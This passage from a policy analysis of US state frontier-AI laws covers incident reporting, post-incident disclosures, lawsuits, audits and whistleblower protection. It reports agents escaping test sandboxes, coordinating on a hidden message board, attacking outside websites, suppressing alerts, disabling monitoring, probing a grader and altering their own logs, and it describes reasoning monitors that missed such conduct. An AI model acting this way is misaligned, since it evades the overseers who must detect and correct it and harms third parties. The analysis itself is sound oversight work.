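Even a good summary might not reach the people who could use it. California's emergency office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the clause that lets officials pass on incident reports does not mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing. They argue that these summaries are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security, where states often lack expertise and the federal government would take the lead. Utah's bill handled this better by letting the AI office send both incident reports and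 summaries to the federal government.

### California's portal so far

California is the only state with a working reporting system. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, has a page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The page gives no count of the reports received.

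Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies are complying. If the office has received no reports, that could mean that nothing reportable has happened, that companies have interpreted the definition narrowly, or that someone has broken the law. The public knows the office's view of the Hugging Face break-in only because legislators and journalists asked. The first yearly report should at least show whether the office has received any reports.

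How the emergency office will sort what it receives is also undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the handling of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also says the state needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the office, so it has hired at least one person who knows the subject.

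The office may soon receive more incident reports. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the 85-page plan would extend disclosure to losses of control like the Hugging Face break-in if the legislature agrees.

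### Should the reports be public?

Security is the best argument for confidentiality. An account of how an agent escaped could help another agent escape or reveal an unfixed flaw to hackers. Delaney and colleagues note that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. They also suggest that companies consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read a published report and learn from it.

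Confidentiality should also make companies more candid. Alder's engineers will write more freely about their mistakes if competitors and reporters cannot read the report. But an exemption from the public-records law does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its report in a lawsuit. The law requires only two sentences, and Alder's lawyers will want a short report even with the exemption.

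The main argument for publication is that outsiders can contribute a lot. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, critics and employees of rival companies began analyzing the Hugging Face break-in within days and asked many of the questions officials would need to ask. Few state offices could assemble that much expertise. Other companies may have the same flaw that an agent exploited, and they cannot fix it if the only description is in a confidential file in Sacramento. Arnold and Llerena propose letting governments warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

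Much of this conflict is about timing. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product often give its maker around 90 days to fix it before they publish. A state could similarly warn affected companies immediately, then publish each report a few months later without the details that would help an attacker. California's exemption has no end date, so a report stays exempt even years after everyone has fixed the flaw it describes.

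Delaying publication would still leave companies with a reason not to report incidents. They decide for themselves whether an event meets the definition, and a published report could lead to lawsuits that cost far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If Alder knew its report would become public, it would have a strong reason to conclude that the altered logs did not show a "material" increase in risk. Publication would therefore work better with a definition that leaves companies less room for judgment.

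## What companies disclose and change after an incident

Developers report incidents to the state in confidence, so most of what the public knows about a serious AI incident comes from statements the company chose to make. No state AI law sets requirements for the content of these statements.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, promised a technical report "in the coming weeks", and said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review (OpenAI, 2026). On 26 August it published the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a long summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

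The summary is most useful for its account of missed warnings. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided not to stop the test.

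On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its hacking tests. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the people leading the response did not realize that agents had been using the server to communicate. Within days the agents built a new board, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack, an alarm led OpenAI to it.

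OpenAI already had a system that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It published this even though the disclosure was embarrassing and no state AI law required it.

The summary also describes what OpenAI has changed or will change:

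- It now monitors reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- It is isolating test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other.
- It is training models to stop, or ask for help, when a task is broken or impossible.
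- Its largest planned training run remains on hold while it gathers more evidence that its models are safe.

The 30-minute rule is easy to check in principle because alerts and pauses leave timestamps, but OpenAI holds the timestamps. The promise about the training run is much harder to check because OpenAI does not say how much evidence would be enough to resume the run. It could resume at any time and say it had kept its word. OpenAI also promises "clearer rules" on who can stop a test or approve restarting it, but the summary does not include them.

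The legal status of these promises is also uncertain. SB 53 binds OpenAI to its safety plan, which the company wrote before the break-in. If OpenAI never adds the 30-minute rule to that plan, it can probably drop the rule without breaking SB 53 or telling anyone. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August, and a new version would be a natural place for the rule.

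OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack in depth but said much less about other incidents, such as the hijacking of a German website in May. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Without some account of the other 79, readers can't tell whether the new safeguards address a typical problem.

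### What 15 attorneys general asked for

On 3 August, three weeks before OpenAI published its findings, 15 state attorneys general told its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, signed the letter, but those of California, New York and Illinois, the states with AI safety laws, did not.

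The letter demands that OpenAI preserve 11 categories of records, including any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves and any internal complaints about how the company tested models. It also demands that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers, and that it stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it "shows that it can conduct such activities in a controlled and responsible way".

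The attorneys general did not ask OpenAI to publish anything, or to send them the records yet. They also did not say what evidence would show that the tests were under control, or who would decide. To enforce this demand, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that the tests broke an existing law.

One signatory, Alabama attorney general Steve Marshall, went further on 21 August by opening an investigation and subpoenaing OpenAI for documents (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain information that OpenAI left out of its own account. But investigators usually keep what they collect confidential unless they sue, so the public might wait years to see any of it.

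### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own.

Their work changed the public account of the attack. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The attorneys general had written that the agents wanted to steal an answer key. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out the answers and mostly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached those answers.

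The terms of the investigation excluded the questions that matter most for a post-incident plan. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This period excluded the warnings in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Redwood Research says both sides agreed to leave out other subjects too, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

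According to The Decoder, METR argued in July that a full investigation should also trace the behavior to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address them. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The agreement with OpenAI covered roughly the narrower version.

OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information other than the general scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model behind the attack. The researchers also could not run that model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

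For their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. This speaks well of OpenAI, but it also means that the quality of the investigation depended on the company's goodwill.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says that the agents sometimes made mistakes that took a while to catch, and that it cannot rule out that the agents lied.

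METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. In their report, the researchers admit they knew that being harsh might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but even honest investigators will always face this pressure if they need a company's invitation.

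### Anthropic's two accounts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic said at the time that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have believed its targets were part of a simulation.

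In September, Anthropic partly retracted this. A closer analysis found that Claude had tended to ignore or misread strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and had behaved recklessly. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that involved internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR's outside investigation, so the investigation improved Anthropic's account before METR published anything. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

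Anthropic's account is easier to check than OpenAI's for two reasons. Anthropic published the full transcript of its worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, so that others can analyze it. It also reported results from a test that it could repeat on later models. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and is unsure how well they predict real-world behavior. But if a future model takes such an action 50 percent of the time, readers will know that something has gone wrong.

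Anthropic also reported that one of its fixes, a new monitor that reviews models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) contains the main promises. Anthropic asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow certain practices. They must check that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation and, ideally, have the model try to escape first under close supervision. They should confirm that each task is solvable, because models given impossible tasks look for ways around them. Prompts should tell a model not to use the internet rather than tell it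 that it has no access. The testing organizations could confirm whether they follow these practices, so Anthropic is not the only possible source of that information.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR did not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

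### Child safety after the Raine lawsuit

On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is as close as OpenAI came to explaining publicly what went wrong. The post did not discuss Adam's conversations or explain why, if the family's account is right, hundreds of automated flags had not led anyone to intervene.

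That September, OpenAI introduced parental controls. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, restrict certain features, and in some cases receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. A journalist or parent can test much of this by setting up two accounts, but cannot test OpenAI's internal monitoring this way. It is harder to check how often the system misses a teenager in danger.

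In October 2025 OpenAI reported how an updated version of GPT-5 handled more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its responses met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. That is a real improvement if the test is fair, but OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and used an automated grader. The remaining 9 percent could include anything from clumsy wording to dangerous advice.

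California Attorney General Rob Bonta spoke with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A coalition of attorneys general later wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Of these, recall procedures would come closest to a post-incident duty, because a company would have to decide in advance when to withdraw a faulty chatbot.

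In June 2026 a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI for internal documents about the safety of minors, among other subjects. OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls (The Indian Express, *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*). It also said that ChatGPT now directs people in difficulty to "real-world resources and trusted human contacts" (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general*). OpenAI didn't say in either statement how well these features work. The subpoena might produce evidence of this, but only the states would receive it.

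### The school shooting in British Columbia

Khaleej Times reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025, but decided that the activity did not point to a credible and imminent plan for violence, and did not tell the police until after the attack.

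Canada's minister for AI summoned OpenAI to Ottawa to explain itself. OpenAI then promised to refer more cases to the police, give Canadian police a direct contact, and get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, as the shooter had done. It said that under its new criteria it would have referred the shooter's first account to the police.

This is a better promise than "we will strengthen our safeguards", because it specifies what would have happened differently. But an outsider would need the conversations and the exact criteria to check it. OpenAI could make the policy easier to judge by publishing how many accounts it bans for violent content, how many it reports to the police, and how often the police find a real threat. The last number matters because a company that has just been blamed for staying silent may start reporting people who were writing fiction or venting.

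Even if the shooting had happened in California, the state's law would not have required a report about the shooter's account, for much the same reasons that it does not cover Adam Raine's death. If companies had to publish a post-incident plan only after critical safety incidents, they would not have to publish one in either case.

### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with "possible corrective measures". The Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

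A company that follows the EU's code of practice sends a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved in an incident, depending on the type of incident. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root causes, and what the company has done or intends to do. California's form includes none of these details beyond a short description of the incident.

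Unlike the American laws, the code also links incidents to safety plans. A company must reassess its plan if it has reason to think the plan is no longer adequate, for example because of a serious incident or near miss, though it may conclude that the plan is still adequate. Each model also has a separate risk report, which the company must update if an incident seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable.

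These duties have weaknesses. The reports go to regulators, and the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their plans and model reports, and only where this is necessary to address the risks. Companies also have no separate duty to report near misses or to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison by Gomez and colleagues that found both gaps.

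The third weakness is that the Act mainly covers models released on the European market, and the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. METR estimates that about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI could therefore have owed the AI Office a report on the public model's small part in the attack, while arguing that the law did not cover the rest.

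### What a mandatory post-incident plan could contain

Arnold and Llerena raised three groups of questions about the break-in: how alarming it was, whether the company's safety practices were adequate, and whether its systems are secure now. A law could require companies to answer these questions publicly. The table lists the minimum contents of such a disclosure and compares them with OpenAI's summary of 26 August. The last two rows are additions to Arnold and Llerena's questions.

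| The plan must state | Did OpenAI's summary do so? |
|---|---|
| When the incident began, when the company detected it and when it ended | Yes |
| Earlier warnings, and what the company did about each | Mostly |
| Who was affected, and when the company told them | Partly |
| Which models and safeguards were involved, and how they differed from the public product | Mostly |
| The likely causes, and how sure the company is of each | Partly |
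| Each change, with a deadline and a way to measure it | Changes, but few measures and no deadlines |
| What must be true before the company restarts the activity | Only vaguely |
| Whether the company knows of similar incidents | Partly |
| Who outside the company will check the changes, and when | No |

OpenAI gave a good account of what had happened but a poor one of what it would do next. This is probably typical of voluntary disclosures, because a company under pressure has good reasons to explain an incident but few to set itself deadlines.

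Alder, the invented company whose coding agent altered its own logs in March 2027, could promise to "strengthen monitoring of internal agents", and nobody could show that it had failed. Under a rule like the one in the table, it would have to write something like "By 1 June, every internal agent will send its logs to a server that the agent cannot change. By 1 September, an outside auditor will report what share of agents do so." If the auditor found that only 70 percent did, everyone could see that Alder was behind.

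The law would also need to make these promises binding. The simplest way would be to treat them as changes to the safety plan, which Alder must already follow. It would then have to publish and justify any later decision to weaken them.

Two deadlines would work better than one. A company could publish the basic facts and any emergency measures within about two weeks, then the full plan within 60 days. OpenAI took 36 days to go from first announcing an attack involving about 700 agents to publishing its full account, so 60 days seems reasonable. The company should report after six months on whether it has kept each promise.

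Writing such a plan for every small incident would be too much work. Lawmakers could require one only when an incident harms people outside the company, or when the regulator asks for one because an internal event looks serious. To cover cases like Adam Raine's, the requirement would also have to apply to deaths and serious injuries to which a chatbot may have contributed. The company should be able to publish the plan without quoting anyone's private conversations.

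### Objections to mandatory plans

Companies would worry most about lawsuits, with good reason. The attorneys general quoted OpenAI's announcement in their letter, and California's lawsuit relies partly on what OpenAI has admitted. Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found. If candid companies are sued first, others will disclose less.

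American courts already generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant had been negligent. But this rule does not cover the company's explanation of what went wrong, and California's courts do not apply it to strict liability claims, which the Raine family is making. Lawmakers could extend the protection to the whole plan, so that nobody could use it as an admission of fault, though a company that lied in its plan should get no protection. Plaintiffs could still obtain the underlying records and use those to prove their case.

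Security is the best argument for keeping incident reports confidential, but it is a more limited problem here. OpenAI's summary names the server software that its agents exploited and describes several methods they used. OpenAI had told the software's maker about one of the flaws weeks earlier. A law could let companies withhold details of unfixed flaws and require them to add the details once a fix is available. Marking significant redactions, as METR does, would also help because readers could see where something was missing.

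Anthropic's first analysis, published in July, was mostly accurate about what the models had done, but it made errors about why they had done it and how many incidents there were. Anthropic said it had limited the analysis because it wanted to disclose quickly. This supports the objection that a company forced to explain an incident quickly will get it wrong, but waiting until September would have left the public without any account for six more weeks. An early statement should therefore stick mainly to events and emergency measures, and label its explanations as provisional.

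Requiring companies to correct the record would matter more than giving them extra time. California lets companies choose whether to amend an incident report, but a company should have to correct its public safety plan, and say what it got wrong, soon after it discovers a significant error.

Companies might also stop inviting outside investigators if the law required them to publish a plan anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic each negotiated their own terms with METR, and a company that disliked the results could refuse next time. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities will need investigative powers to uncover facts that nobody knew to ask about in advance. After a serious incident, a regulator with such powers could appoint the investigator and decide what to examine, including whether the company's fixes are likely to work. The investigator would no longer need the company's permission to examine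 these questions, but would still need its help to understand the data.

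## How false or broken plans are caught

Alder, the invented company with the strict safety plan, gave outside specialists 450 hours to attack its model's safeguards instead of the 500 it had promised. If Alder's release summary mentions only "extensive outside testing", readers can't tell that it broke the plan. An attorney general could find out by demanding Alder's records, an auditor could check the specialists' invoices, or an employee might tell the state.

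Watchdog groups catch some violations by comparing published documents, as the Midas Project tried to do with GPT-5.3-Codex, but they can't make a company show them anything it hasn't published.

### What a violation costs

California's penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for them. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, the same amounts as Utah's H.B. 286. The Illinois attorney general can also seek civil penalties.

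A company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes and $3 million about every 39 minutes.

A better test of deterrence is to compare the fine with what a company gains by breaking its plan. If Alder is this size and a new model will raise its revenue by 1 percent, or about $7.7 million a week, skipping a two-week test would bring in about $15 million before costs. Alder would probably profit even if California were certain to catch it and impose the maximum fine. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected fine is $100,000, and the maximum would have to be over about $150 million for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

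The state might find several violations in one release, for instance if Alder also published a misleading summary. Even then, Alder would pay only a few million dollars.

This calculation leaves out some costs that could be much larger than the fine. A judge who found that Alder had broken consumer-protection law could issue an injunction that kept the new model off the market. If that lasted a month, Alder would lose about $33 million in revenue. Business customers might leave a company that had lied about safety. People suing Alder over an injury could also use what the state uncovered as evidence, and the damages might far exceed any fine under SB 53.

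None of these costs is likely to arise unless somebody discovers the violation.

### The state's investigation of OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can investigate companies under general powers that do not depend on SB 53. In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of that month he subpoenaed OpenAI. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office also asked anyone with information about similar incidents to contact the state.

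On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company responded to the subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had not found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

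The investigation did lead OpenAI to make one important admission, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. KPBS reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be minor, and without a definition of "lost control", nobody can compare the figure with another company's.

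A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools than an investigation because a judge supervises the exchange of evidence and can punish a party that withholds it. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this can happen only if the case doesn't settle before trial. A settlement could bring safeguards sooner, but the public might never see the evidence.

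### The claims against OpenAI

Bonta makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. He says OpenAI actually removed protections from its models during the tests and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

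OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed supports part of this. Whether the company deceived anyone will depend on its exact words and when it published them. Courts often treat vague praise, such as "robust", as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on, but a promise of constant oversight is easier to prove false.

The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms or interferes with a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim doesn't depend on a false statement, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had never published anything about safety.

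California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. That paint was in a great many Californian homes, whereas Hugging Face is based in New York and the other known targets include an Australian government health portal and a German website. The state may therefore have trouble showing that the attacks affected enough Californians. Bonta's complaint relies heavily on possible future harm, including the danger to any computer connected to the internet.

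Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and give up any profits from them. The order would also require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). An order like this would last longer than a voluntary promise. Bonta alleges that on 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, then ended it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report.

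Bonta also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counts each misleading message to a customer as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

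Pusateri objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem, and pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The objection is fair, but it could hurt OpenAI in court. If every laboratory knew that agents behave this way, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The stronger safeguards might persuade a judge that an injunction is no longer needed, but they don't answer the allegation that earlier statements were misleading.

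No court has ruled on any of this.

### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

The suit has no separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's first page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and Bonta requests penalties under the Unfair Competition Law rather than SB 53's $1 million.

A plaintiff could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a violation of another statute can prove unfair competition. News reports don't indicate that Bonta has done this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* describes the claim as being about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, and the Associated Press account does not mention SB 53 either.

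Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, something SB 53 seems to prohibit. Headwaters Wire reports that one of these policies was the continuous monitoring required by OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework.

Bonta has not explained why he chose the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53, but SB 53 would have been harder to use. By July, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, so it could argue that the law no longer bound it to the older plan. The state's emergency office had also said the break-in was not a reportable incident. And SB 53 bans only false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the plan, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about any kind of safety, and the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive.

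### Published statements as evidence

If Bonta wins on his first claim, companies could be liable for what they say in a blog post or voluntary policy, even if it isn't in their legal safety plan. Moving detailed promises out of the legal plan, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, would then give companies less protection.

Other plaintiffs are trying the same approach. Florida sued OpenAI before California did, and the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on incidents made public since July, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to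 the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs such as these nonprofits can use this law only if they have lost money or property through the practice they are challenging.

A company's honest statements can also be used against it. To show that the attack was foreseeable, Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. He also cites its disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Using such statements as evidence could give companies a perverse incentive to say nothing.

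Companies will probably respond by publishing less or using vaguer words. A duty to publish a safety plan limits how little a large developer can publish, because the plan must address each required topic, but it does little to prevent vagueness. Because Birch's plan is vague, it would be hard to sue Birch either for deception or for breaking the plan.

Investigations can also start late because investigators, unlike regular auditors, usually need a lead before they know what to ask for. Bonta could compare OpenAI's assurances with its conduct because the break-in had exposed both. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

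### Audits

Of the three states' frontier AI laws, only Illinois's requires an audit, starting in 2028. California has begun with rules for auditors instead. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject, which the law firm WilmerHale summarizes on Mondaq.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits it covers in California. From 2029, auditors must meet independence and transparency requirements and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, private bodies that check whether AI models and systems comply with laws and standards. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules for their qualifications, independence and operation. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a framework of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia.

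These laws should make it easier to find a competent auditor, but SB 53 still does not require frontier developers in California to hire one. The timing is also poor, because Illinois will require its first audits a year before California's standards for auditors apply. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models.

California's SB 1119, which Newsom also signed in September, does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits. Utah's H.B. 286 only required a company to describe in its child protection plan how it used third parties. SB 1119 also lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf, while H.B. 286 left enforcement of the plan to the attorney general.

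The right to sue could make the audits more useful. If an auditor warned that a chatbot handled suicidal teenagers badly and the operator ignored the warning, a family's lawyers would want that report. But this also gives the operator a reason to prefer an auditor who words warnings mildly.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays always has a reason to go easy on it. If Alder's auditor reports that the specialists worked 450 hours instead of 500, Alder can hire another auditor next year. The auditor could protect its contract without lying, by calling the missing 50 hours immaterial or accepting Alder's explanation unchecked. Rules on independence can stop an auditor from owning shares in Alder or selling it other services, but the auditor will still want to be rehired.

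Removing the fee would help only partly. METR's researchers felt a similar pressure even though OpenAI paid them nothing, because companies can choose whether to have an investigation.

A state could solve more of the problem by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a levy on large developers, and having a second auditor recheck some of the work. New York already plans to fund its AI office with such a levy. Finding enough auditors would be harder, because few outsiders know how to examine a frontier model, and many who do have worked for one of the companies or might want to.

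What an audit catches also depends on the standard it applies. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its safety plan would catch Alder and pass Birch. Yearly audits can also be too slow. OpenAI's agents went from their first known message to an attack on another company in about two months. An auditor who visited in January would have seen none of it, though a good one might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models' reasoning during hacking tests.

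### Employees who speak up

Employees can notice such problems as they happen. In the Alder example, the accountant who pays the specialists' invoice might be the first to know about the missing 50 hours. Whether she can safely tell anyone depends on where she works.

SB 53's whistleblower section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover Alder's accountant. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. H.B. 286 would have covered every employee of a frontier developer, including the accountant.

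| | California SB 53 | Utah H.B. 286 (failed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A specific and substantial threat to public safety or to a minor, or a violation of the act |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The state's AI office, in writing, or the company's internal reporting process |
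| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Court orders, reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| What they must prove | That the report contributed to the retaliation; the company must then prove it would have acted anyway | That the company retaliated because of the report |

The criticism of California's law is right about the text but overstates the gap. An older state law already protects all kinds of employees who report suspected violations of law to the government. Breaking a safety plan violates SB 53, so Alder's accountant could probably rely on the older law if she told the attorney general about the invoice.

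The narrow definition matters more when a company does something dangerous but legal. Suppose Birch's plan says nothing about testing a model for help with biological weapons, and a sales engineer learns that the model readily gives it. Birch may not have broken any law, so the older protection might not apply. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken, but only from employees whose job includes managing that danger.

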